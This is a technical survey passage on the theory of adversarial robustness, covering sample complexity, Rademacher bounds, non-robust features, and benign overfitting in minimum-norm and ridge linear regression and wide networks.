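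The required number of examples therefore lies between $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\ln d$ and $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$, up to constants. Kumano proves a similar result for examples in a transformer's input. One example is enough for standard prediction, while robust prediction with the same excess error requires on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples.

The distribution of the data also affects how many examples robustness requires. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, each coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and is only weakly correlated with the class. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first needs only one example. A similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the data that networks needed for robustness on handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black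 or white. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On a collection of more than 600,000 images of house numbers, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer training examples than accuracy under attack did.

### Rademacher complexity under attack

These results concern particular distributions. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, looked for limits that hold for any distribution. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random signs $s_i=\pm1$ on the training inputs:

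$$\mathfrak R=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_s\Big[\sup_{h}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,h(x_i,y_i)\Big].$$

If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with high probability, for every function in the class at once, the risk on fresh data exceeds the training risk by at most twice the complexity of the losses plus a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. The same bound holds for adversarial risk, with worst-case losses in place of standard ones.

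For a linear classifier with a max-norm budget, the worst-case value of $y\,w\cdot x$ is $y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The sum of $n$ random signs is typically about $\sqrt n$ in size, so the new term adds at most about $\varepsilon\|w\|_1/\sqrt n$ to the complexity. If the class limits the Euclidean length of $w$ to $W$, then $\|w\|_1$ can be as large as $W\sqrt d$, and the extra complexity is of order $\varepsilon W\sqrt{d/n}$. Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches this up to a constant factor. If the class instead limits $\|w\|_1$ to $W$, the term is $\varepsilon W/\sqrt n$, which does not depend on the dimension $d$. In their experiments on handwritten digits, penalising $\|w\|_1$ narrowed the gap between adversarial risk on training and test data.

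They also prove that the factor $\sqrt{d/n}$ appears for neural networks when only the product of the layers' largest stretching factors is limited. The corresponding bound without an adversary grows only logarithmically with dimension, but it applies only when a second norm of each layer is also limited, so the two bounds cover different classes of networks.

Rademacher complexity covers the worst function in a class, so bounds based on it can be far too loose for a particular learner. In the Gaussian problem of Schmidt and colleagues, the bound for weights of limited Euclidean length requires about $\sqrt d$ examples even for standard risk, though one is enough. Its requirement for robustness is roughly right.

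Later bounds for deep networks also grew with depth, width and the spread of the data. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) removes these factors by measuring how fast the loss can rise as an input moves a given distance. The complexity of these rates of increase limits the gap between adversarial and ordinary complexity. But the new bound shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. For $n = 50{,}000$ images with $d = 3{,}072$ values each, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.996 and $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.004, so more images would barely tighten the new bound.

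### When more data raises the standard risk

Under adversarial training, extra data can also reduce standard accuracy. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, by Min, Chen and Karbasi, studies two Gaussian classes and a linear loss, $-y\,w\cdot x$, with each weight limited to between $-W$ and $W$. A single feature is enough to show how this happens. Let $a$ be the average of $y_ix_i$ over the training set. Adversarial training maximises $wa-\varepsilon|w|$, so it sets $w$ to $W$ if $a>\varepsilon$, to $-W$ if $a<-\varepsilon$, and to zero otherwise.

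Suppose the feature has mean $y$ and standard deviation 2, and $\varepsilon=1.5$, so the adversary can reverse the feature's mean, as it does with the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues. As the training set grows, $a$ settles near 1, which is below $\varepsilon$, so training discards the feature. Its average weight is about $0.30W$ with one or four examples, $0.16W$ with 16 and less than $0.01W$ with 100. The standard loss rises as the weight falls. Models trained on few examples do better on ordinary inputs only because chance often pushes $a$ above $\varepsilon$.

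Min and colleagues state a theorem with three regimes. More data always lowers the standard loss if $\varepsilon$ is well below the feature's mean, and eventually raises it if $\varepsilon$ is above the mean. If $\varepsilon$ is just below the mean, the loss falls, rises and falls again. The weight rule above, which follows from their definitions, does not produce this middle regime. For any $\varepsilon$ below the mean, more data makes $a>\varepsilon$ more likely and $a<-\varepsilon$ less likely, so the loss can only fall. Their simulation, which used classification error instead of the linear loss, is better evidence for the middle regime. With mean and standard deviation both equal to 1, and $\varepsilon$ between 0.7 and 1, the error rose as data were added and then fell.

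*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group, proved that more data can widen the gap in standard performance between adversarially and ordinarily trained models. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar effect on images of digits, where adversarial training improved standard accuracy when training images were few and lowered it when they were plentiful. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, adversarial training with perturbations of up to 8/255 of the pixel range lowered standard accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6% and raised accuracy under attack from zero to 41.9%.

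### Predictive but fragile features in photographs

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) tests whether photographs contain weak features like those in the model. It defines a feature as any number computed from an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if a small perturbation can destroy or reverse that correlation.

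In their main experiment, they trained a new network only on images whose labels look wrong to a person. For each training image, they chose a target class, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class, and labelled the image with that class. For example, a picture of a dog with an invisible change might be labelled "cat". They then tested the new network on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

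| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet with merged classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed class for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is stronger evidence than the random-target result, because random-target perturbations may also shift visible features slightly towards the target, and a network could learn a little from that. When every dog is labelled a cat, a network that relied on visible features would consistently call real dogs cats. The network's 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from patterns in the perturbations that also occur in real photographs of the target class, rather than from fitted noise, which would not carry over to new images.

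In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built training images that kept only the features an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy and considerable robustness, so fragility depends on the data as well as the training method. They accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a network could learn nothing useful about real images.

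*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reproduces the CIFAR-10 results and uses an ensemble of models to separate attacks that manipulate predictive features from those that do not. It calls the second kind adversarial bugs. Adversarially trained networks resisted the bugs well but failed once the perturbation budget was large enough to alter predictive features. Datasets built to contain only robust features also contained non-robust ones, which weakens the second experiment. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the design on five medical image collections and finds useful non-robust features throughout.

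*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a different explanation of the relabelling result. A network can represent more features than it has units by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. An adversary can activate many unrelated features slightly, and their overlaps add up to a large change in the target feature. On this account, a network can learn from the relabelled images because the perturbations contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another.

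They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 units. Networks whose features overlapped more were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In an image network they could measure overlap only indirectly and could not alter it, so the evidence that overlap causes fragility comes from the small networks. The two explanations are compatible, since a feature can be both predictive and stored in a way that makes it easy to disturb.

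Non-robust features do not always help on ordinary images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test photographs on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to these features. It also cites a 2023 argument that non-robust features are shortcuts, useful for supervised training but not for other ways of learning from images.

A model also doesn't need fragile features to be accurate. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple two-class problem with many perfectly accurate classifiers, at least one of which is also perfectly robust. Ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, and only adversarial training finds one that is both accurate and robust.

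## Minimum-norm linear regression on noisy data

Hao and Zhang study a regression problem in which the true function is robust but ordinary training finds a fragile one because the labels are noisy. The true function is a weighted sum $w^{\ast}\cdot x$ of the inputs, and each training label is this sum plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The input has more coordinates than there are training examples, and training returns the minimum-norm interpolator. Under the conditions for benign overfitting, the interpolator's standard risk tends to zero as the number of training examples grows, but Hao and Zhang prove that its adversarial risk grows without limit unless the noise is very weak.

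### How the weights store the noise

Rotate the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated, and order them by variance, $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$. The theory assumes that these coordinates are independent and, once rescaled to variance 1, have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Suppose that a few directions have high variance and carry most of the true function, while a great many others have low variance. Define, with sums over the low-variance directions only,

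$$T=\sum_j\lambda_j,\qquad D=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

$T$ is their total variance. $D$ is their effective number, which equals the actual number when all their variances are equal.

Let $u_i$ be the low-variance part of training input $i$. Its squared length is close to $T$, and the inner product of two different $u_i$ has mean zero and standard deviation $T/\sqrt D$. When $D$ is much larger than $n$, the $n$ vectors are therefore nearly orthogonal, which makes noise easy to memorise. If label $i$ is too high by $\xi_i$, adding $(\xi_i/T)\,u_i$ to the weights raises the prediction at input $i$ by about $\xi_i$ and barely changes it at the other training inputs.

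The minimum-norm interpolator does approximately this for every label at once. It estimates the weights of the high-variance directions much as ordinary least squares would, and stores the noise in the vector

$$v=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i\,u_i .$$

The $n$ pieces of $v$ are nearly orthogonal, and piece $i$ has squared length $\xi_i^2/T$, so together they add about $n\sigma^2/T$ to the squared norm. On a fresh input $x$, piece $i$ changes the prediction by $(\xi_i/T)(u_i\cdot x)$, which has variance $\sigma^2/D$. These changes have random signs, so only their variances add up:

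$$\text{added squared norm}\approx\frac{n\sigma^2}{T},\qquad\text{added standard risk}\approx\frac{n\sigma^2}{D}.$$

This is where the spurious weights in the earlier numerical example could have come from. That model had 100,000 directions of variance 0.0001, so $T=10$ and $D=100{,}000$. With $n=1{,}000$ examples and $\sigma^2=0.25$, memorising the noise adds 25 to the squared norm and 0.0025 to the standard risk, exactly the values assumed there. (For Gaussian inputs, the exact averages are about 1% higher.)

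### Effective ranks and the conditions for benign overfitting

Bartlett and colleagues made the division into high and low variance precise. For each $k$, they set aside the $k$ directions of highest variance and compute two effective ranks of the rest:

$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad D_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

$r_k$ and $D_k$ both equal the number of remaining directions if those directions all have the same variance, and $r_k$ never exceeds $D_k$. The division falls at $k^{\ast}$, the smallest $k$ for which $r_k\ge bn$, where $b$ is a constant. Beyond that point no single direction dominates, and the low-variance parts of the training inputs behave like the nearly orthogonal vectors above. In the example, $r_0=11$ and $r_1=100{,}000$, so $k^{\ast}=1$ and the division comes after the first coordinate.

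Bartlett and colleagues prove that the noise adds to the standard risk, up to constant factors,

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^{\ast}}{n}+\frac{n}{D_{k^{\ast}}}\right).$$

The second term is the one derived above. The first comes from the $k^{\ast}$ high-variance directions, each of which adds $\sigma^2/n$ to the risk, as in ordinary least squares. If $k^{\ast}$ exceeds a certain fraction of $n$, the standard risk stays above a fixed multiple of $\sigma^2$ and overfitting is not benign. The fit can also distort the true weights, but this error vanishes if $r_0$, the ratio of the total variance to the largest variance, is small compared with $n$. They therefore call a sequence of problems benign if $r_0/n$, $k^{\ast}/n$ and $n/D_{k^{\ast}}$ all tend to zero.

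To meet both requirements, the variances must fall slowly enough to leave many comparable directions, yet fast enough to keep their sum small. For a fixed distribution in infinitely many dimensions, very few decay rates do this. With variances of $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, overfitting is benign only if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta>1$. Benign overfitting is much easier to obtain when the dimension is finite and grows with the sample size. For example, Bartlett and colleagues start from variances that decay exponentially and add the same small variance to each of $d$ coordinates. Overfitting is then benign exactly when $d$ grows faster than $n$ and the total added variance is small compared with $n$, though not exponentially small.

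Later papers study a wider class of estimators. *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (2020) extends the noise bounds to every ridge penalty and adds bounds on the distortion of the true weights, which Hao and Zhang use. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) covers exact fits that minimise other norms. These fits usually have no closed-form expression.

### One risk falls while the other rises

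The first theorem of Hao and Zhang assumes that $k^{\ast}/n$ and $n/D_{k^{\ast}}$ tend to zero, together with two conditions on the true weights:

$$\sum_{i>k^{\ast}}\lambda_i\,(w^{\ast}_i)^2\to0,\qquad\left(\frac Tn\right)^2\sum_{i\le k^{\ast}}\frac{(w^{\ast}_i)^2}{\lambda_i}\to0 .$$

The first condition means that the low-variance directions contribute almost nothing to the true function, and the second means that the fit hardly shrinks the weights of the other directions. If $\sigma^2$ is also much larger than $T/n$, the standard risk tends to zero, but the adversarial risk is at least a constant times $\varepsilon^2n\sigma^2/T$ and so diverges for any fixed perturbation budget $\varepsilon$.

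The table continues the example. The total variance $T$ stays at 10 and $\sigma^2$ at 0.25, while the number of low-variance directions grows like $n^2$. The last column assumes Gaussian inputs and a correct weight of 1 on the first coordinate.

| Training examples | Low-variance directions | Standard risk from stored noise | Squared norm of stored noise | Adversarial risk, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
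| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.0025 | 25 | 1.12 |
| 4,000 | 1.6 million | 0.0006 | 100 | 4.12 |
| 16,000 | 25.6 million | 0.00016 | 400 | 16.12 |

Quadrupling the data divides the standard risk by four and multiplies the squared norm by four.

In this example, the standard risk falls only if the dimension grows. With 4,000 examples and only 100,000 low-variance directions, the noise would add 0.01 to the standard risk, and both risks would be higher than with 1,000 examples. But the two risks can also diverge for a single fixed distribution. Bartlett and colleagues show that variances of $k^{-1}\ln^{-2}(k+1)$ are benign. For these variances, the formulas give a noise term that falls like $1/\ln n$ and a squared norm that grows like $n\ln n$. Going from a thousand examples to a million halves the noise term and multiplies the squared norm by about 2,000.

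A larger $T$ would reduce the squared norm but worsen the fit. The low-variance directions act as a built-in penalty that multiplies the weight of a direction with variance $\lambda$ by about $n/(n+T/\lambda)$. In the example with 1,000 examples, raising $T$ from 10 to 1,000 would reduce the squared norm of the stored noise to 0.25, but it would also halve the weight on the first coordinate, which raises the standard risk to about 0.25. If the true function has a fixed weight on a direction of fixed variance, the standard risk can therefore approach zero only if $T/n$ does. With noise of fixed variance, $n\sigma^2/T$ must then diverge, so benign overfitting of such noise always makes the fit fragile in this model.

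Choosing a different linear interpolator does not help, because the minimum-norm interpolator has the smallest weight norm $\|w\|$ of all exact fits. This norm is also the model's Lipschitz constant, and the adversarial risk is at least $\varepsilon^2\|w\|^2$, so the risk diverges for every linear model that fits the labels exactly. This partly answers the objection in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) that results about specific interpolators leave open whether others are more robust. The argument does not cover nonlinear interpolators, which Peng and Yang study in fixed dimension. The divergence is consistent with theorems that a smooth exact fit requires many parameters, because having that many parameters may not be enough.

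The estimate $n\sigma^2/T$ is also close to an upper limit. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) gives an upper bound on the minimum norm, which for Euclidean length is roughly $\|w^{\ast}\|+\sigma\sqrt{n/T}$. In the case with 1,000 examples, the bound is 6 and the actual norm is about 5.1. The paper uses the bound to prove that minimum-norm interpolation reaches the best possible standard risk, so a model can predict ordinary inputs extremely well even when its norm grows at this rate.

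### Why the divergence needs noise

Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and $\xi$ the vector of label errors. The minimum-norm interpolator is

$$\hat w=X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}(Xw^{\ast}+\xi)=Pw^{\ast}+X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}\xi ,$$

where $P$ projects onto the space that the training inputs span. Without noise only $Pw^{\ast}$ remains. A projection cannot lengthen a vector, so the model's norm is at most that of the true weights. By the bounds for linear models, its adversarial risk is then at most twice the sum of its standard risk and $\varepsilon^2\|w^{\ast}\|^2$. Hao and Zhang conclude that fitting the noise is what makes the model fragile, although a penalised fit can still be more robust than a noise-free interpolator.

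Even a small amount of noise can add as much to the squared norm as the true weights do. In the case with 1,000 examples, each adds 1 when the noise variance is $T/n = 0.01$, which is 1% of the variance of the true function. With 100,000 examples and the same $T$, a noise variance of 0.0001 would be enough.

### What a ridge penalty can repair

Ridge regression minimises the average squared training error plus $\rho\|w\|^2$. The penalty replaces $T$ by $T+n\rho$ in the denominator of $v$ for the low-variance directions, so the model stores only a fraction $T/(T+n\rho)$ of each label error. The squared norm of the stored noise falls to $n\sigma^2T/(T+n\rho)^2$, but the penalty also shrinks the true weights. The approximate values below are for the case with 1,000 examples and now include the shrinkage and the noise in the first weight.

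| Fit | Standard risk | Squared norm | Adversarial risk, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator ($\rho=0$) | 0.0029 | 26 | 1.1 |
| Ridge, $\rho=0.05$ | 0.0035 | 1.6 | 0.09 |
| Ridge, $\rho=1$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Least squares on the first coordinate alone | 0.00025 | 1.0 | 0.045 |

A small penalty removes most of the fragility and does little harm. Discarding the low-variance directions works better and brings the adversarial risk close to the true function's 0.04. The example is easy because the true function depends on a single high-variance direction. Hao and Zhang's second theorem covers problems in which the true function depends on many directions with gradually decreasing variance. It adds three assumptions to those of the first theorem.

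- *Slow decay.* Write $M$ for the larger of $k^{\ast}/n$ and $n/D_{k^{\ast}}$, and define the cross effective rank

$$s_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i(w_i^{\ast})^2\big)\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)}{\|w^{\ast}\|^2\,\lambda_{k+1}^2}.$$

It must reach $n\sqrt M$ at some index $m$ below $k^{\ast}$, so neither the variances nor the true weights may fall too quickly. Raising the penalty from about $\lambda_{k^{\ast}+1}$ to the variance of any far stronger direction must also multiply the distortion of the true weights by a factor that grows without limit. Finally, the noise must exceed $T/n$ by a growing factor, as before, but stay small enough relative to the signal that $\sigma^2\sum_{i>m}\lambda_i/(n\lambda_m^2)$ and $\sigma^2\sum_{i\le m}1/(n\lambda_i)$ both tend to zero.

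Under these conditions, for every penalty $\rho>0$ and every budget $\varepsilon>0$,

$$\frac{\text{standard risk at }\rho}{\|w^{\ast}\|^2\times\text{standard risk at }0}+\frac{\text{adversarial risk at }\rho}{\varepsilon^2}\;\to\;\infty .$$

The formula compares the standard risk with that of the interpolator, which itself tends to zero. A penalty can therefore keep the adversarial risk bounded and still let the standard risk tend to zero, as long as it does so more slowly than the interpolator's. Hao and Zhang summarise the result as a proof that no penalty makes both risks small, which is a stronger claim than the formula supports.

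In one of their examples, the variances are $i^{-(1+1/\sqrt n)}$, the squared true weights are $1/(i\log^2(i+1))$, and the noise variance is $n^{-1/4}$. Both $T$ and $k^{\ast}$ are then about $\sqrt n$. Ignoring logarithms, the interpolator's standard risk falls like $n^{-1/2}$, while its squared norm grows at least like $n^{1/4}$. A penalty of $\rho=n^{-3/8}$ keeps the squared norm bounded, but the standard risk then falls like $n^{-3/8}$. With a million examples, and ignoring constants, the standard risk is 0.006 with the penalty and 0.001 without it. The penalty slows learning in this case, but both the standard and adversarial risks are well behaved.

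The proof treats small, large and intermediate penalties separately. If $\rho$ is at most $T/n$, the penalty has little effect, and the adversarial risk is still at least of order $\varepsilon^2n\sigma^2/T$. If $\rho$ exceeds the largest variance, the model shrinks the whole true function, and its standard risk is comparable to that of always predicting zero. For penalties between $T/n$ and $\lambda_m$, Hao and Zhang show that the error from distorted weights, multiplied by the squared norm, is at least of order $\sigma^2\|w^{\ast}\|^2\sqrt M$. Since $\sqrt M$ is much larger than $M$ when $M$ is small, keeping the norm bounded makes this error much larger than the roughly $\sigma^2M$ that noise adds to the interpolator's standard risk. Penalties above $\lambda_m$ distort the true weights even more.

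Hao and Zhang name several exceptions to the trade-off. If the variances or the true weights decay rapidly, a model that keeps only the first few directions can learn quickly and be robust, as in the last row of the table. They consider this truncation unnatural because one rarely knows the covariance well enough to choose the cutoff. If the length of the true weight vector tends to zero, a larger penalty lowers the adversarial risk without noticeably slowing the fall in standard risk. The trade-off also disappears when the noise is weak.

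### Wide two-layer networks

Hao and Zhang extend the first theorem to networks with one hidden layer, in the regime that the neural tangent kernel describes. The weights of a very wide network barely move in training, so they replace the network by its first-order expansion around its random starting weights. The expansion is linear in the weights but not in the input. Gradient descent then finds the exact fit closest to the starting weights, which plays the role of the minimum-norm interpolator. They assume that the expansion can represent the true function with weights near the starting ones. If the real target lies outside this class, they count the remaining error as part of $\sigma^2$, so $\sigma^2$ can be positive even when the labels are correct.

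Let $V$ be the total variance of the inputs over all directions. Under conditions similar to those for the linear model, the standard risk tends to zero and the adversarial risk is at least a constant times

$$\varepsilon^2\sigma^2\,\frac{nT}{V^2}.$$

When the low-variance directions hold most of the variance, $V$ is close to $T$ and this is the linear bound again.

The lower bound can grow very slowly. In the paper's example, the inputs have $n^2$ coordinates, one with variance 1 and the others with variances of order $n^{-6/5}$. The bound then grows like $n^{1/5}$, so increasing it tenfold takes 100,000 times as many examples. The theorem also requires the width to grow faster than the square of the input dimension. With 1,000 examples in this problem, that square is $10^{12}$, so the result describes a limit that no practical network approaches.

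The main step of the proof is to show that the network behaves almost linearly on such data. The kernel compares two inputs through their lengths and the angle between them. In high dimension, two random inputs are almost at right angles, and over so narrow a range of angles the kernel is nearly a straight-line function of the inner product. The matrix of kernel values is therefore close to

$$\text{a constant matrix}\;+\;\frac1{2d}\Big(XX^{\top}+\big(1-\tfrac1\pi\big)V\,I\Big),$$

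where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first part in the bracket is the matrix from linear regression. The second acts like a ridge penalty with $n\rho\approx0.68\,V$, which weakens the stored noise by a constant factor but does not stop it from growing.

In *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) argue that this theorem's stringent assumptions about the true function effectively reduce the kernel to a linear model. The theorem's proof supports this criticism, although much of the reduction comes from the assumed input distribution. The theorem shows that a wide network that acts like linear regression inherits its fragility. It gives little information about networks that learn curved functions of a few inputs, for which Hou and colleagues prove a separate result in fixed dimension.

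### Linear classifiers that fit noisy labels and remain robust

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their inputs belong to two classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and each coordinate has independent noise of roughly constant variance. A small constant share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong. They train a linear classifier adversarially by gradient descent on the loss

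$$\sum_{i=1}^n\exp\big(-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+\varepsilon\|w\|\big),$$

where the second term in the exponent is the damage that the worst Euclidean shift can do. The dimension must be at least of order $n^2\log n$ and also of order $n\|\mu\|^2$. A flat boundary can then separate the training examples whatever their labels, and the classifier fits all of them, including the wrong ones.

Chen and colleagues prove that, after long training, the adversarial risk is at most

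$$\eta+\exp\left(-C'\left(\frac{\|\mu\|^2-4\varepsilon\|\mu\|}{(C''+\varepsilon)\sqrt d}-\varepsilon\right)^2\right)$$

for constants $C'$ and $C''$. The bound on the standard risk is the same without the final $-\varepsilon$. If $\|\mu\|$ grows like $d^r$ with $r$ above 1/4 and at most 1/2, both bounds tend to $\eta$. They measure the risks against noisy labels, so an error rate of about $\eta$ is nearly the best possible.

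Their simulations used 50 training examples with 10% of the labels wrong, and Euclidean shifts of up to 0.1. With $\|\mu\|=d^{0.3}$ or $d^{0.4}$, both risks fell steadily towards 10% as the dimension grew. With $\|\mu\|=d^{0.2}$, which is below the threshold, both risks fell at first and then rose. Training error was zero throughout. Small two-layer networks behaved similarly. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) later extended the theory to neural networks under an assumption about the data distribution.

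Hao and Zhang regard this result as consistent with their own because its noise level is low. But $\eta$ is a constant that need not shrink as the data grow, so the explanation must be the size of the noise relative to $T/n$. In the classification problem, $T$ is about $d$, so $T/n$ is at least of order $n\log n$. Bounded label noise can't exceed that, so the condition for divergence fails. Memorising a wrong label takes only a tiny weight because so much variance is available.

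In regression, such a large $T$ would make the standard risk high, because the fit would shrink the true function almost to zero. This shrinkage does not harm a classifier, because only the sign of its output matters. Minimum-norm regression on the $\pm1$ labels would typically output about $n\|\mu\|^2/d$ on a fresh input. The condition on $d$ keeps this well below 1, so the squared error would be close to that of always predicting zero, even though the sign would nearly always be right.

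The adversary is also weaker relative to the distance between the class means, $2\|\mu\|$, which grows with the dimension while Chen and colleagues keep $\varepsilon$ below a constant. The best classifier, with weights $\mu$, has its boundary at distance $\|\mu\|$ from each mean. For the trained classifier, that distance is at most of order $\|\mu\|^2\sqrt{n/d}$, which their condition on $d$ makes a small fraction of $\|\mu\|$. An adversary with a budget equal to a fixed share of $\|\mu\|$ could therefore defeat the trained classifier while barely affecting the best one. Schmidt and colleagues used a budget of that kind in the Gaussian problem where robustness needed many more examples than accuracy.

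Adversarial training explains little of the contrast. The proof bounds the distance from the class means to the boundary, then subtracts $\varepsilon$ for the attack. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero in the first step gives a bound for ordinary training, whose adversarial risk also tends to $\eta$ when $r$ is above 1/4.

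## Linear models trained without label noise

The adversarial risk of the minimum-norm interpolator diverges when it memorises enough label noise, but Hao and Zhang's projection argument rules this out when the labels are correct. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) proved in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that a ridge penalty, which prevents an exact fit, can still lower a linear model's adversarial risk when every training label is correct. In their regression problem, the reduction is only a few per cent.

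### Error along the true weights and at right angles to them

Each input $x$ has $d$ independent standard normal coordinates, and its label is exactly $w^{\ast}\cdot x$, where $w^{\ast}$ has length 1. The dimension $d$ and the number of examples $n$ grow together at a fixed ratio $d/n$. The adversary may only shift $x$ by a vector of length up to $\varepsilon$ at right angles to $w^{\ast}$, which leaves the label unchanged.

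Split the model's weights into a multiple $w_{\parallel}$ of $w^{\ast}$ and a remainder $w_{\perp}$ at right angles to it. The error then has two parts:

$$A=(1-w_{\parallel})^2,\qquad B=\|w_{\perp}\|^2 .$$

The parallel error $A$ measures how far the model's estimate of the true signal's strength is from the correct value. The orthogonal error $B$ comes from spurious weights. Every coordinate has variance 1, so the standard risk is $A+B$.

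The adversary can exploit only the spurious weights, so $w_{\perp}$ replaces $w$ in the attack term of the earlier linear formula, and the worst error at $x$ is $|x\cdot(w-w^{\ast})|+\varepsilon\|w_{\perp}\|$. The first term is the absolute value of a normal variable with variance $A+B$, and its mean is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sqrt{A+B}$. Squaring and averaging gives the exact adversarial risk:

$$R_{\varepsilon}=A+(1+\varepsilon^2)B+2\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{B(A+B)} .$$

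Without label noise, the interpolator is the projection of $w^{\ast}$ onto the span of the $n$ training inputs, a random $n$-dimensional subspace, so $A$ and $B$ follow from geometry. On average, this projection keeps a fraction $n/d$ of the squared length of $w^{\ast}$, so $w_{\parallel}$ and $\|w\|^2$ are both close to $n/d$. If $d=2n$, then $w_{\parallel}$ is about 0.5 and both parts of the error are about 0.25.

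For a ridge penalty $\rho$, Donhauser and colleagues obtain the limits from random matrix theory. Without noise, and with $\gamma=d/n$, their formulas reduce to

$$\sqrt A=s(\rho)=\frac{\gamma-1-\rho+\sqrt{(\gamma-1-\rho)^2+4\gamma\rho}}{2\gamma},\qquad A+B=s(\rho)-\rho\,s'(\rho).$$

Their simulations with 1,000 examples closely matched the predicted risks. The table applies the formulas at $d/n=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.4$.

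| Model | Parallel error | Orthogonal error | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Ridge with the best penalty, $\rho\approx0.2$ | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Interpolator multiplied by 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Always predicting zero | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Why shrinking helps

Shrinking the interpolator slightly lowers its adversarial risk for every positive budget, even though the interpolator already gives the true signal only half its proper weight. Multiplying the interpolator by a factor $c$ changes its standard risk to $1-(n/d)(2c-c^2)$, which is lowest at $c=1$ and therefore almost flat nearby. Reducing $c$ slightly below 1 barely changes the standard risk, but it shrinks the spurious weights in proportion to $c$. The same holds for ridge regression, because the slope of $A+B$ is zero at $\rho=0$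 while $B$ is already falling.

Simple rescaling does slightly better than ridge regression here. A ridge penalty shrinks some directions more than others, depending on how much the training inputs vary along them. In this problem all directions have the same true variance, so differences in the sample are due to chance. Rescaling multiplies all weights by the same factor, so the ratio of signal to spurious weight stays the same.

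The gain is small. At $d/n=2$ the best penalty lowers the adversarial risk by about 3%, from 0.766 to 0.746, and multiplying by 0.8 lowers it by about 5%. The penalty helps far more when the label noise has a variance of 0.2, one of the settings that Donhauser and colleagues plot.

| Label noise variance | $d/n$ | Adversarial risk, interpolator | Adversarial risk, best ridge | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
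| 0 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 3% |
| 0 | 5 | 1.05 | 0.98 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.13 | 0.86 | 24% |

The gain at $d/n=5$ is larger only because the interpolator is worse there than a model that always predicts zero. The best ridge model beats that zero model by just 2%.

Much of the damage comes from the adversary's freedom to choose a different shift for each input. Donhauser and colleagues point out that their adversarial risk is also an upper bound on the risk when the average input changes, for example because of a miscalibrated sensor. But a shift shared by all inputs raises some errors and lowers others, so the product term in the formula disappears. At $d/n=2$, the interpolator's risk is then at most 0.54, compared with 0.77 when the shift can vary by input.

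### How this fits with the projection argument

Hao and Zhang write that a noise-free interpolator is always robust, meaning that its adversarial risk cannot grow without limit for a fixed budget. The risk is bounded because the projection of $w^{\ast}$ is never longer than $w^{\ast}$ itself. At $d/n=2$ it stays at 0.77 however large the problem becomes. This result is compatible with the paper by Donhauser and colleagues, whose title seems to contradict it, because they compare the interpolator with other fits to the same data and show that one does better. Hao and Zhang describe the adversarial effect in this setting as mild.

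The problem is also not an example of benign overfitting. When every direction has equal variance, $n$ examples determine only $n$ of the $d$ coordinates of the true weights, and the standard risk stays at 0.50.

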